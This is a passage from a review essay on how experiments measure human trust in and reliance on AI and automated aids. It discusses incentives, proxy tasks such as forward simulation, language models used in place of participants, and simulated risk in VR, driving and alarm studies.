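| Vereschak and colleagues | 65 quantitative studies, to January 2021 | All but 12 studies in the whole review | 20 (31%) |
| Mehrotra and colleagues | 46 user studies, 2012 to June 2022 | 36 (78%) | About 11 (24%) |
| Kaur and colleagues | 97 papers with online workers, to November 2023 | Not counted | 52 (54%) mention a bonus |

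### Has practice changed?

Kaur and colleagues' 2026 review covers literature up to November 2023. Participants could earn a bonus in 52 of its 97 papers, a much larger share than the 12 of 65 quantitative studies in which Vereschak and colleagues found money at stake. The difference doesn't show that trust researchers have become more careful about risk, because Kaur and colleagues included only studies with online workers, who expect to be paid, and many studies of AI-assisted decisions are not about trust.

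A bonus also doesn't always put anything at stake. Most of the bonuses depended on performance. One study paid $5 to participants whose accuracy exceeded 65%, and another paid five cents for each correct prediction and deducted two cents for each wrong one. But some researchers paid a fixed bonus to everyone who completed a survey, which gave participants no incentive to be accurate. In one study, the researchers told participants that at least the best half would receive $2, and then paid everyone. Those participants had nothing at stake but believed they did, and that belief is what matters if trust requires perceived risk.

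Researchers often say little about these choices. Eight of the 97 papers did not mention incentives. Kaur and colleagues report that another 41 mentioned only base pay, but their other totals imply 36. They count 83 papers that mentioned base pay, 47 of which also mentioned a bonus. Just over a third of the papers stated a purpose for using incentives, usually to make the experiment more realistic, and only 12 discussed how the incentives might have affected the results.

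None of these counts covers the years in which most research on chatbots appeared. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies from a November 2025 search. They selected studies that involved risk, uncertainty or conflicting information, so one would expect these to have more at stake than most. In several, however, the researchers told participants about a risk but attached no material consequences to it. Two of the six concerned ChatGPT, and neither tested experimentally whether people relied on it less after it made mistakes. Fike and colleagues also note that researchers disagree about what makes a situation "high-risk". Six studies are too few to show how common any practice is, but nothing in them suggests that research on language models has moved towards real stakes.

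### Choosing an adviser in an imaginary situation

In some recent studies, participants' choices have no consequences. In a vignette study, participants read short descriptions of imaginary situations and say what they would do. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *A race to belief*, gave 30 such scenarios to 102 psychology and nursing students in Colombia. For each scenario, the students moved a slider between 0 (much rather consult an AI such as ChatGPT) and 100 (much rather consult a person). They took part during class and received only course credit. A smaller study by the same authors, *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025), used similar scenarios, such as wanting to find the year the light bulb was invented or wanting revenge on someone.

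The students in the slider study preferred the AI for factual questions and people for social ones. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas analysed response times with a model that assumes evidence for one option builds up gradually as a person decides. They concluded that the students had little initial bias towards either adviser, and that their preferences came from how quickly the evidence built up after they read the scenario.

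The researchers describe these answers as revealed preferences, economists' term for preferences that people show through their actual choices. But the students did not consult anyone or see an answer that could have been wrong, and they lost nothing by picking a bad adviser. In the smaller study, the authors describe trust as accepting a degree of risk and vulnerability, which their task did not require. The answers are reasonable evidence of where students think they would look for help, but much weaker evidence of whether they would act on what ChatGPT told them.

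### When a simplified task is enough

Simplified tasks give researchers more control. If a researcher compares two kinds of explanation in a hospital, differences between patients, workloads and colleagues can easily hide the effect. In a laboratory, all participants can see the same cases under the same conditions. Lai and colleagues point out that artificial tasks give researchers even more control, though the results may not apply elsewhere. For example, participants who have to predict what an alien would eat can't draw on prior knowledge, so if one group does better, the explanation it saw is the likely cause.

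Simplified tasks also make experiments easier to replicate. Another team can reuse the same past loan applications and AI recommendations, but it can't repeat a month of a bank's live decisions. The team also needs to know what the original participants stood to gain or lose, so the gaps that Kaur and colleagues found in the reporting of incentives make replication harder.

Many questions about AI systems also don't involve trust. A researcher may want to know whether people understand an explanation, find a tool easy to use, or consider a lending rule fair. Participants don't need to be vulnerable to answer these questions. The questionnaire in *Usable Is Not Enough* was a sensible way to find out whether people thought the tool was usable, though it could not show how they would treat the tool's errors in a review of their own.

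A simple task for studying trust can have real stakes, as Bauer and colleagues' investment game did. Researchers who remove both the stakes and the realistic detail, then draw conclusions about trust in real decisions, assume that their results carry over.

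## Do proxy tasks give the same results as decision tasks?

Researchers who use forward simulation, a task in which people predict the AI's answers, expect an explanation that does well in this task to also do well when people use the AI to make decisions. Buçinca and colleagues tested this by running both tasks with the same photographs of meals. Of two kinds of explanation, participants trusted one more when they predicted the AI's answers and the other more when they answered for themselves. Later researchers often cite this result as evidence that proxy tasks give misleading results.

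### Two tasks with the same meals

All 24 questions were about whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on a plate. The researchers simulated the AI, made it answer a quarter of the questions incorrectly, and provided two kinds of explanation for its answers. For half the session, participants saw four photographs of meals that the AI had classed as similar to the plate. Buçinca and colleagues call these explanations inductive, because people have to work out the general pattern from examples. For the other half, participants saw a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised. These explanations are deductive, because they apply general facts about ingredients to the plate. Participants could spot errors from either kind of explanation, for example by noticing that the AI had matched churros and chocolate with sweet potato fries, or had mistaken apples and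 beets for avocados and bacon.

In the forward simulation, 183 participants (after exclusions) knew the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer from its explanation. They trusted the AI slightly more when it gave examples than when it listed ingredients, and 62% said they would rather use the version with examples to assess meals. They also found the ingredient lists a little more mentally demanding (2.94 out of 5, against 2.79 for the examples).

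In the decision task, 102 other people judged the meals themselves. Of these, 65 saw recommendations with both kinds of explanation, 19 saw recommendations alone, and 18 had no AI. The 65 who saw explanations trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, and 63% preferred that version.

| | Forward simulation, examples | Forward simulation, ingredients | Decision task, examples | Decision task, ingredients |
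|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct answers when the AI made an error | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |
| Correct answers overall | 64% | 64% | about 74% | about 73% |

An answer counts as correct in the forward simulation if it correctly predicts the AI, and in the decision task if it is right about the meal. The last two overall figures are calculated from the accuracy that Buçinca and colleagues report for right and wrong recommendations.

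The decision task also showed that the explanation people trusted more made the AI's errors harder to catch. Participants trusted the ingredient lists more, but when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly only 48% of the time with ingredients, compared with 63% with examples. When the AI was right, they did about equally well with either explanation (81% with ingredients and 78% with examples).

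The people without an AI answered only 46% of the questions correctly, slightly worse than tossing a coin. If that small group is typical, participants who caught the AI's errors with the help of examples must have learned something useful about the meal from those examples, rather than relying only on their own knowledge of food.

Overall accuracy does not show this difference. Participants who saw explanations were right 74% of the time, and they would have scored 75% by copying the AI every time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out more generally that people who follow all of an accurate system's advice can perform well without relying on it appropriately, since they are merely complying. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends measuring how well people recover from errors, as well as their trust and confidence.

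### Attention and mental effort

Buçinca and colleagues explain the reversal by the effort each task requires, since people avoid hard thinking when they can. In the forward simulation, participants had to study the explanations to predict the AI's output, so they preferred the kind that took less work. In the decision task, they could accept the recommendation without reading the explanation closely. The researchers suspect that people found the ingredient lists too demanding and followed the AI to avoid examining them, which would explain the missed errors. People may also have thought the AI more competent because its explanations seemed to require more thought.

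A small in-person study appeared to support this account. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task while thinking aloud, and their preferences resembled those from the forward simulation. Eight preferred the examples, nine said they trusted them more, and ten found them easier to understand. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that talking about the explanations made people pay attention to them. If so, thinking aloud, a standard method for studying how people make decisions, also affects how they make them.

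This is weak evidence. If people had no preference, a split of eight to three or wider would still occur about 23% of the time. Graduate students in a laboratory may also like different explanations from online workers. Many of the eleven said that examples made errors easier to spot, yet they agreed with the AI's wrong recommendations more often when it gave examples. This doesn't fit the account, because people who were paying closer attention should have caught more of these errors.

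It is also doubtful that the forward simulation made people think hard. The screen showed the true answer, and the AI was right about 75% of the time, so a participant who ignored every explanation and repeated the true answer would have predicted the AI correctly about 75% of the time. Participants predicted it correctly 64% of the time. The whole session took them seven minutes on average, which leaves less than 18 seconds per question even if the questionnaires took no time. Buçinca and colleagues did not report how long people looked at the explanations in either task, and they reported ratings of mental demand only for the forward simulation.

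Uncertainty is another possible explanation, and it doesn't require any difference in attention. Only people in the decision task were unsure of the fat content, so only they needed facts about the meal, which a list that includes nuts and cream cheese provides. One think-aloud participant reasoned that an AI that recognised steak would know more about its fat than the participant did. This would explain why people in the decision task trusted the ingredient lists more and missed more errors, since anyone who relies on a list for facts will go wrong when the list is wrong.

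### What the meal experiments can show

Buçinca and colleagues ran the two tasks as separate experiments and did not assign people to them at random. They paid $2 for the forward simulation and $5 for the decision task, which took about three minutes longer. They asked about trust after every 12 questions in the forward simulation and after every four in the decision task. Participants in the decision task saw what the AI recommended. The researchers describe no step in which participants in the forward simulation learned the AI's answer, so these participants may have rated their trust in an AI whose decisions they had only guessed.

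The differences in trust are small, at 0.15 and 0.24 points on a five-point scale, but chance alone probably doesn't explain the reversal. The gap between the two explanations shifted by 0.39 points from one task to the other. A rough calculation, not in the paper but based on the published test statistics, gives this shift a standard error of about 0.12, so a shift this large would rarely happen by chance. The researchers state that they repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results, though they give no figures. No other team appears to have published a replication. The reversal is probably real for these meals and these explanations, but any of the differences between the experiments could have contributed to it.

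None of those differences put participants at risk. Buçinca and colleagues report no performance bonus for either task, so participants lost nothing by accepting a wrong answer and, as the earlier calculation about verification showed, had no financial reason to check one. The decision task therefore made them no more vulnerable, in Lee and See's sense, than the proxy task did. The experiments are evidence that trust ratings can depend on what people do with an AI, but not that people need something to lose before they can trust it.

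Even the decision task in Buçinca and colleagues' study was only partly a decision. *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (2023), a study of how people use charts and other visualisations, distinguishes judgements about what is the case from decisions about what to do. By this distinction, saying that a meal is more than 30% fat is a judgement, and choosing whether to eat it would be a decision. Buçinca and colleagues therefore compared a simplified task with a somewhat less simplified one. The 2023 study compared judgements with closely matched decisions. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people's decisions were more accurate than their judgements in emotionally charged scenarios, and less biased towards leaving things as they were. They conclude that researchers cannot safely use judgements as proxies for decisions.

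### When the same people predict and decide

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) had the same people do both tasks, which avoided the problem of comparing different groups. In their first experiment, 1,250 online workers were paid a flat $2.50 to estimate the prices of New York apartments, most of them with the help of a model. For each apartment, the workers who had a model guessed its prediction, saw it, and then gave their own estimate.

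The model multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed amount and added up the results. Some participants had a version that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others had one that used eight. Some could see the fixed amounts, and others saw only the predicted price. The researchers chose ten ordinary test apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded prediction, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how they presented the model.

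As expected, people who could see the workings of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its workings hidden. This matters because participants would have done better on average by copying the model. A researcher who used only the forward simulation would have concluded that the simple, visible model was better, though it had no such advantage when people set their own prices.

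What people said about the model was also a poor guide to how much they followed it. Those with the simple, visible model were slightly more confident that it was right (by 0.25 points on a five-point scale), but they did not follow it more. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth, the other main results reappeared, but this difference in confidence did not clearly do so.

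The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced the apartment. Surprisingly, people who could see this amount on their screens corrected the error less than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from the odd layout. In a later experiment, they added a message that pointed out unusual apartments, and the difference between the two groups nearly disappeared.

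These experiments are hard to reconcile with the idea that proxy and decision results differ only because people ignore the AI when they make decisions. Everyone had to predict the model's output before giving a price, so everyone had to think about the model. If ignoring the AI were the only cause, the proxy and decision results should have agreed here. Attending to a model may even hurt people's decisions, if it leaves them with less attention for the apartment.

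The proxy did predict the decision result in one case. People who could see the workings of the eight-feature model were the worst at predicting its output. They also strayed furthest from its predictions and made the least accurate estimates of their own. This pattern appeared in both the first experiment and the repeat, though the researchers had not predicted it. Forward simulation would have given a designer good reason to avoid that version, even though it could not identify a version that people would use better than the rest.

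*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) defends forward simulation on similar grounds. Its participants predicted an AI's decisions in 20 test cases where they had no prior knowledge to draw on. The paper acknowledges that such results may not carry over to how well people and AI perform together, but describes the ability to predict the AI as a minimal requirement. An explanation that can't help people predict the AI even under these controlled conditions is unlikely to improve their decisions in practice.

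Forward simulation is a reasonable way to screen explanations, but a low score doesn't always mean people will use a model badly. In the apartment experiments, people predicted the outputs of models with hidden workings less accurately than those of the simple, visible model, but followed both kinds about as closely. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also measured reliance and confidence rather than trust, so they can't show whether forward simulation predicts how much people trust a model when making a decision.

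### Two versions of one decision task

Two experiments can lead to different conclusions even when both use a decision task and real experts. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues revised an earlier study by Jesus and colleagues in which three professional fraud analysts reviewed online purchases. The analysts saw details of each purchase, sometimes with a model's fraud score and an explanation of it. In the earlier study, half the purchases were fraudulent, the analysts could only approve or decline them, and the researchers counted correct decisions.

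Amarasinghe and colleagues gave the same three analysts purchases they had not seen before. They used the actual fraud rate of 15% and let the analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague. They estimated that approving a fraudulent purchase would cost the merchant three times its price in revenue. Declining a legitimate one would cost 0.8 times its price, because some customers would pay another way and most would come back.

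Jesus and colleagues had found that analysts became less accurate when they saw the model's score, and that explanations restored much of the loss. In the revised study, the score made analysts more accurate and the explanations added nothing:

| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 77% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Details and score | 82% | 8.9% | 51 |
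| Details, score and a genuine explanation (three methods) | 81–83% | 9.7–11.6% | 58–67 |
| Details, score and a random explanation | 83% | 9.0% | 56 |

The differences in lost revenue were not statistically significant, and explanations made of randomly chosen features worked about as well as genuine ones. Yet the analysts felt sure of their decisions 24% of the time with the score alone and up to 36% with a genuine explanation. As in the meal experiments, self-reports were a poor measure of performance.

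Setting the fraud rate at 50% is convenient for an experimenter but can distort the results. At that rate, approving every purchase is right 50% of the time. At the real rate of 15%, it is right 85% of the time, which is better than the analysts did, but it would let every fraud through. Analysts who are used to seeing little fraud may also misjudge cases if the experimenter raises the rate without telling them.

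Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, and the analysts worked through the conditions in a mostly fixed order, so it isn't clear which change mattered. Three analysts are also too few to represent the profession. The revised study was more realistic but no riskier, because the purchases dated from 2019 and a wrong decision cost the merchant nothing. The dollar figures changed how the researchers scored the decisions but didn't give the analysts more to lose.

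*A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) argues more broadly for realistic tasks. It criticises studies in which, for example, people decide on college admissions though they have no such role in real life. According to the survey, people with no stake, interest or experience in a task make less effort, and the studies with the most consistent findings tend to use tasks close to their participants' real ones. "Stake" here mostly means having a job or a need that involves the task, rather than having money on the outcome, and the two may affect effort separately.

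### Language models in place of participants

Forward simulation remains common. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses it to compare how well people understand different explanations. The paper also uses a related task, counterfactual simulation, in which people change one fact about a case to make the AI give a different answer.

Some researchers now use language models instead of human participants. In *ConSim* (2025), a language model reads the explanations and predicts another AI's output, and its accuracy is the score for the explanations. This makes large evaluations much cheaper. But as the title of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability: LLM Simulators Can Bypass Explanations* (2026) indicates, a language model may predict the right output without using the explanation. A human participant who already knows the subject could do the same, which is why *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*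 used a task where prior knowledge didn't help.

Language models can also stand in for people in a task about reliance. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) builds on a study in which people saw the beginning of an AI's answer on a screen and chose whether to use the finished answer or look the matter up themselves. The researchers put matching questions to language models and checked whether the subject of the question changed the models' choices as it had changed people's. In the most accurate test, which used the model Mistral Small, the estimated effects were off by 8.3 percentage points. That is more than twice the error of about 3.5 points that the researchers calculate would come from repeating the study with the same number of people.

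### Choosing a simplified task to fit the use

Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that simplified experiments should keep the essence of the application, but this leaves open what the essence is. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, propose starting from what people want to use the explanation for. They asked 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 online workers with investment experience to rate how important 12 properties of explanations are for uses such as auditing a model or getting help with a decision.

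For decision support, the highest-rated property of an explanation was showing how certain the AI is (4.31 out of 5). Completeness, which means that the explanation either covers everything the AI considers or applies to many of its recommendations, scored 3.34 for decision support but 4.28 for auditing. Forward simulation, in which people predict an AI's answers in new cases, requires the general understanding that a complete explanation provides, so it may be a better proxy for auditing than for decision support.

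Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), in *Explainability in Focus*, report similar recommendations from a seminar of researchers who built on this work. For audits, they count the auditor's actual understanding among the most important measures and consider reliance irrelevant. They also outline a decision-support experiment in which nurses choose which of ten patients should get an available intensive-care bed, first alone and then with an AI's ranking. The main measures are whether the nurses choose the right patient and whether they follow the AI when they should. Predicting the AI's ranking is optional and "not as crucial for this task".

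For decision support, Liao and colleagues suggest replacing forward simulation with a task in which people judge from the explanation whether the AI's prediction is uncertain. With a loan application, the participant would judge whether to be wary of the AI's recommendation instead of predicting what it will be. This is closer to what a loan officer needs to know before following the recommendation. This task might also have favoured the example photographs in the meal experiments, since those helped people catch the AI's errors.

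So far this is only a plausible idea. The ratings record what people think they would need from an explanation, and Liao and colleagues did not test whether the new task predicts how well people decide. A direct test would randomly assign people to the uncertainty task or a decision task, with the same cases, explanations and pay, and check whether the same explanation did best in both. Researchers might have to repeat the test for each kind of decision, since *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that the kind of AI support that helps people depends on the task.

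## Does threatened or simulated harm change trust and reliance?

The meal and apartment experiments changed the task but left participants with nothing to lose. Finding out whether risk matters requires keeping the task the same and changing the risk. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have done this with route planners, alarms and simulated vehicles. They can't put participants in real danger, so they have told them stories about danger, threatened to keep them longer, offered them money and taken some of it back, or stood them on a high ramp in virtual reality.

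Raising the risk could change how much people trust the system. It could also change how much they rely on it while their trust stays the same, as Mayer and colleagues' model predicts. Or it could tie reliance more closely to trust, so that people who trust the system rely on it and people who distrust it don't, even though both groups would have behaved much the same with nothing at stake.

### Imagined danger

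A cover story is the easiest way to add risk. Perkins and colleagues (2010) gave participants an automated route planner and varied the driving hazards they would supposedly meet. Participants relied on the planner less when the story made the route more dangerous.

Lyons and Stokes (2012) appear to have found the opposite. Their participants chose a route for a military convoy with help from a human adviser and an automated tool that showed where earlier attacks had taken place. When the scenario made an attack more likely, participants relied more on the tool than on the adviser. In a 2015 review of research on trust in automation, Hoff and Bashir suggested that people may generally prefer to rely on machines when the risk is high.

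The experiment can't support that conclusion, because the advisers differed in more than whether they were human or machine. The human adviser recommended a route without giving any reasons, and in the high-risk condition this route always contradicted the record of past attacks, so participants had good grounds to reject it whoever recommended it. To separate the two explanations, Lyons and Stokes would have needed a human adviser who gave reasons or a machine that gave none.

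Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn point out other problems with Lyons and Stokes's study in *In Automation We Trust?*. Lyons and Stokes tested only 40 people, and they recorded which adviser people relied on without asking how much they trusted either one. Pearson and colleagues ran a similar task online with 126 students, who had to pick the safest of three routes through a hostile city. A map showed the sites of past bombings and the areas where insurgents were active, which implicitly favoured one route. An intelligence officer recommended a different route in a 30-second video. The students then rated their trust in the map and in the officer, their workload, and how risky the situation felt.

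Students who perceived one standard deviation more risk trusted the officer 0.23 standard deviations more on average, after controlling for workload and how trusting each student was in general. Perceived risk did not predict trust in the map. Pearson and colleagues conclude that people trust other people more in riskier situations, but every student faced the same situation and only their feelings about it differed. Students who took the exercise seriously may have felt more risk and also found the officer more convincing, in which case neither rating caused the other.

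### A fall in virtual reality

In an experiment published in 2023, psychologists at Humboldt University in Berlin tried to make participants feel in danger. Each participant wore a virtual-reality headset and played an operator who repairs transmitter masts on another planet. To reach a fault, they had to leave a small cabin and cross a ramp by physically walking across the laboratory. The planet's atmosphere could damage the ramp, so they first had to diagnose the current conditions and apply the right protective coating. If they got it wrong and did not turn back quickly, the ramp broke and they fell for a second and a half before the view faded to white. The ramp was 0.5 metres above the ground half the time and 70 metres above it the other half.

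An automated aid helped participants with the diagnosis. For 31 participants, it reported whether anything was wrong and whether the cause was chemical or energetic, and they had to read at least two gauges to work out the rest. For the other 34, it named the exact condition and listed the ingredients of the coating. These participants could act on that information immediately or check it first by reading the same gauges. The aid never made a mistake, but the researchers told participants only that it was very reliable and that they should always check it for their own safety.

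The researchers counted how many of the necessary gauges each person read. They also included a manipulation check, which is a measurement of whether participants felt the risk that an experiment was meant to create. Participants did rate the high ramp as riskier, although the difference shrank as they got used to the height. The researchers had made five predictions:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
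| People who receive a full diagnosis will do better and work faster | Confirmed. They made more correct diagnoses and took about 41 seconds per repair, against 55 for the others |
| Trust and reliance will grow with experience | Confirmed. Trust ratings rose in both groups and both became faster, but only those with a full diagnosis read fewer gauges over time |
| Trust will not depend on the height or on the type of aid | Partly confirmed. Height made no difference, but people with a full diagnosis trusted their aid less at first and caught up by the end |
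| On the low ramp, people with a full diagnosis will check less than the others | Confirmed, with a gap of 0.94 standard deviations |
| On the high ramp, this gap will disappear | Partly confirmed. The gap shrank to 0.69 standard deviations |

People who had a full diagnosis checked it more often at 70 metres than at half a metre, but gave the aid the same trust ratings at both heights. The earlier calculation about verification predicts this pattern, because a longer fall makes an error more serious.

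The group that had to read the gauges anyway read equally many at both heights. If height simply made people nervous and slow to step outside, this group should have changed in the same way as the group with a full diagnosis. Its repairs took 1.7 seconds longer on the high ramp, compared with 3.9 seconds longer for the full-diagnosis group, though that difference in total time could be due to chance.

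The study's design limits what the trust result can show. Participants rated the same faultless aid at both heights within one session, and most people would see no reason to change their rating. The researchers also chose a sample size to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed a small one.

The researchers excluded 17 of the 82 people who came to the laboratory, mostly because of technical faults or because the participants could not do the task. Three of the 17 had never checked the aid. These three must have received full diagnoses, since nobody in the other group could have finished without reading gauges. They behaved identically at both heights, so excluding them makes the effect of risk look somewhat larger.

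The aid was always right, so nobody fell because they had skipped a check. The researchers call skipping checks inappropriate and conclude that experiments without risk may exaggerate how careless people become when automation does more of the work. This conclusion is reasonable for checking, but the experiment included no wrong diagnoses, so it remains unclear whether people who check more in frightening conditions also notice more errors. Fear could help them concentrate or make them misread the gauges.

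### Robots in staged emergencies

Robinette and colleagues staged emergencies in which a robot guided people to an exit. Their studies are the best-known evidence that people may follow a machine too readily when they seem to be in danger. *Conceptualizing overtrust in robots* (2017) discusses why people trust a robot that has already failed.

However, following a robot in an evacuation is hard to interpret as trust. Someone who believes there is a fire has little time to check the robot's directions, and both following and ignoring them are risky. They may follow the robot despite having a low opinion of it if they have no better idea where to go. A participant who does not believe there is a fire may follow the robot because the experimenter evidently wants them to.

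Emergencies are especially hard to make credible on a screen, as the ratings of the simulated evacuation in Vereschak and colleagues' review showed. An alarm in a real building is more convincing, but researchers then have to deceive people about their safety, and participants still know that they came for an experiment. In both cases, researchers need to ask participants what they believed at the time, because otherwise they can't distinguish people who trusted the robot in a dangerous situation from people who were playing along.

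### Risk on simulated roads

Driving simulators can simulate a danger that most adults understand. In *The Influence of Risk on Driver Trust in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Petersen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) had 36 licensed drivers supervise a simulated car while searching for the letter Q among Os on a touchscreen. The car could steer and keep its speed but not get around a stopped vehicle. Drivers earned a point for every Q and lost 25 points for a collision or an emergency stop. The best performers received a cash bonus.

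Each participant drove in clear weather and in fog, once with warnings that were always correct and once with false alarms at three of the ten stopped vehicles. Fog cut the time drivers could see an obstacle from 14 seconds to 7. In preliminary results from 27 of the participants, false alarms reduced trust and fog had little effect on it.

Petersen and colleagues call the false alarms "internal" risk and the fog "external" risk. Only the fog is a risk in the narrower sense that Mayer and colleagues use, which leaves out beliefs about the other party. False alarms show that the system is worse, so we would expect them to reduce trust, and the reduction is not evidence about whether people need danger in order to trust.

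*No Risk No Trust* (2019) found that people's perception of risk in nine driving scenarios depended on the type of traffic and on whether other vehicles behaved abnormally. In a second experiment, participants reported the most trust in an automated car when they had been told it was highly reliable and when they were driving in a low-risk situation.

This may be consistent with the results from the virtual ramp. A crash is more likely when other cars behave oddly, partly because such traffic is harder for an automated system to handle. Participants may have trusted the car less because they expected it to perform worse. The height of the ramp changed how bad a mistake would be but not how good the aid was. If participants reason this way, trust should fall when a dangerous situation also makes the machine more likely to fail, and stay about the same when only the consequences get worse.

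More immersive simulation does not always change what people do. In *How much do you Trust your Self-Driving Car?*, researchers placed participants in a simulated car on a college campus, where they made a series of decisions under time pressure. Decisions followed similar trends online and in person, and participants in both versions described similar experiences and feelings. A mistake by the car at the beginning significantly affected trust. The similarity is encouraging for researchers who want to work online, but neither version exposed anyone to harm, so the study can't show that people would respond similarly in a drive where they could get hurt.

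Researchers still use simulators to study this question. *Human-Automation Trust Development as a Function of Automation Exposure, Familiarity, and Perceived Risk* (2024) extends it to remotely operated aircraft.

### Taking over from an automated teammate

Participants can also lose something real without being in danger. In *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), 30 people each received $50 and then played a seven-minute air-defence game. Some stood to lose $10 if they scored below a set standard, and others $40. Each participant defended one zone with four drones, while an automated teammate defended another with four of its own. Participants could enter the teammate's zone and destroy enemies there.

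The scoring discouraged participants from intervening in the teammate's zone unless they expected the teammate to fail. A red enemy there was worth 50 points if the teammate destroyed it, but only 30 if the participant did. Participants with $40 at stake still intervened more often than those with $10. They also let fewer enemies through but did not score significantly higher, possibly because their interventions lost them points.

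Shaw treats interventions as a measure of distrust and concludes that people under high risk may rely too little on automation and give themselves unnecessary work. That conclusion is plausible, but interventions do not necessarily show distrust. As with checking, higher stakes give people more reason to step in even if they trust the teammate just as much. Shaw also planned to use questionnaires, which could have separated the effect of lower trust from that of higher stakes, but reports only what participants did.

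The air-defence experiment appears to be the first of two in a doctoral dissertation that Shaw supervised, *The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation* (Satterfield, 2016). Satterfield tested whether trust in an autonomous teammate differs between low and high risk, and then whether experience with the automation changes the effect. People who saw the automation fail during training trusted it less, but Satterfield reports mixed findings on whether trust also falls as risk rises. If the air-defence experiment is part of this work, its clear result is weak evidence on its own, especially with only about 15 people in each group.

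### The threat of a longer session

Researchers can put participants' time at risk instead of their money. In a flight-simulator experiment at Old Dominion University, researchers told half of the 40 participants that they would have to repeat the experiment if they performed poorly, but never carried out the threat. Participants used a joystick to keep a moving target inside a square while they watched four engine gauges. A warning light helped them monitor the gauges, but only 14 of its 20 warnings in each session were correct. Everyone did an easier and a harder version of the joystick task.

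The threat worked in the sense that participants believed it. On a scale from 5 to 60, average perceived risk was 30.0 without the threat and 44.4 with it. It had no clear overall effect on trust in the warning light. The researchers did find an interaction with the difficulty of the joystick task when participants rated how well the light performed:

| Average rating of the light's performance | Easier task | Harder task |
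|---|---|---|
| No threat | 46.3 | 42.8 |
| Threat of repeating the session | 45.2 | 48.5 |

As difficulty increased, the ratings fell when nothing was at stake but rose when people faced a repeat. The researchers concluded that people trust automation more when they are busy and perceive a risk.

That conclusion is less certain than it appears from the numbers. Participants reported nearly the same workload for both versions (49.8 and 51.7 on a scale from 6 to 126), so the "harder" task did not feel harder. The interaction had a Bayes factor of 4.6, meaning the data are 4.6 times as likely if the interaction exists as if it doesn't. This is moderate evidence. But the interaction was weaker in ratings of how the light worked, and there was no substantial evidence for it in ratings of what the light was for. With several tests, one moderately supported interaction could easily be due to chance.

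The evidence that the threat had no overall effect on trust is also weak. The Bayes factor of 1.7 only slightly favours no effect. After problems with the eye tracker, the researchers had usable data from 19 people in each group. Groups that small give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which would be very large for a verbal threat. The threat did not clearly change where people looked or how many errors they made either.

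### What changes, trust or behaviour?

The experiments look more consistent when the results for trust and behaviour appear separately:

| Source of risk | Trust in the automation | Behaviour under higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined road hazards (Perkins and colleagues) | Not measured | Less reliance on the planner |
| Imagined attacks (Lyons and Stokes) | Not measured | More reliance on the tool than on the person, but the person gave no reasons |
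| A virtual fall (Berlin) | No difference | More checking by those who could skip it |
| Fog (Petersen and colleagues) | Little difference | Not yet analysed |
| Dangerous traffic (*No Risk No Trust*) | Lower when risk was high | Not the focus |
| Losing $40 instead of $10 (Shaw) | Not reported | More interventions |
| Repeating the session (Old Dominion) | No clear difference | No clear difference |

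Risk made people more careful in three of the five experiments that reported behaviour. Of the remaining two, one had the confound in the advisers and the other was too small to settle much. The virtual ramp provides the strongest evidence, because each person worked at both heights, the manipulation check succeeded, and a second group showed that height alone did not produce the extra checking. Even there the effect was modest, and people with a full diagnosis still checked less than the others when a mistake could send them down 70 metres.

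There is less evidence about trust itself. No experiment shows that people stop trusting, or cannot trust, when the danger goes away. Participants gave the aid similar trust ratings on the low and high ramps. Someone who holds that trust requires risk could object that these participants rated the risk as low, so they were reporting something other than trust. But then the experiment could never count against the theory, because any rating given without risk would be disqualified in advance.

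Based on the gauge readings alone, height would have seemed to reduce trust. This supports the earlier warning against inferring trust from behaviour when the stakes differ.

### Does trust guide behaviour only under risk?

The most ambitious claim in this literature is that people act on their trust only when they have something to lose. If so, experiments without risk could measure trust well and still be little help in predicting what people will do. The main evidence comes from research on alarms, which uses a distinction Meyer drew in the early 2000s between compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting as if there is a problem when the alarm sounds. Reliance, in a narrower sense than Lee and See's, means carrying on as if nothing is wrong while the alarm is silent.

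False alarms reduce compliance, because people who have heard many of them begin to ignore the alarm. When people know that the alarm misses problems, they keep looking for themselves while it is silent, so their reliance falls. Some researchers inferred that people have two separate kinds of trust, one for when the alarm sounds and one for when it is silent.

Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, tested this inference with 88 people who flew a simulated aircraft while responding to an alarm system. Everyone used one system that was right 90% of the time and one that was right 60%. The errors were mostly false alarms for some participants and mostly misses for others. The researchers told half the participants that poor performance would lengthen the session without extra pay.

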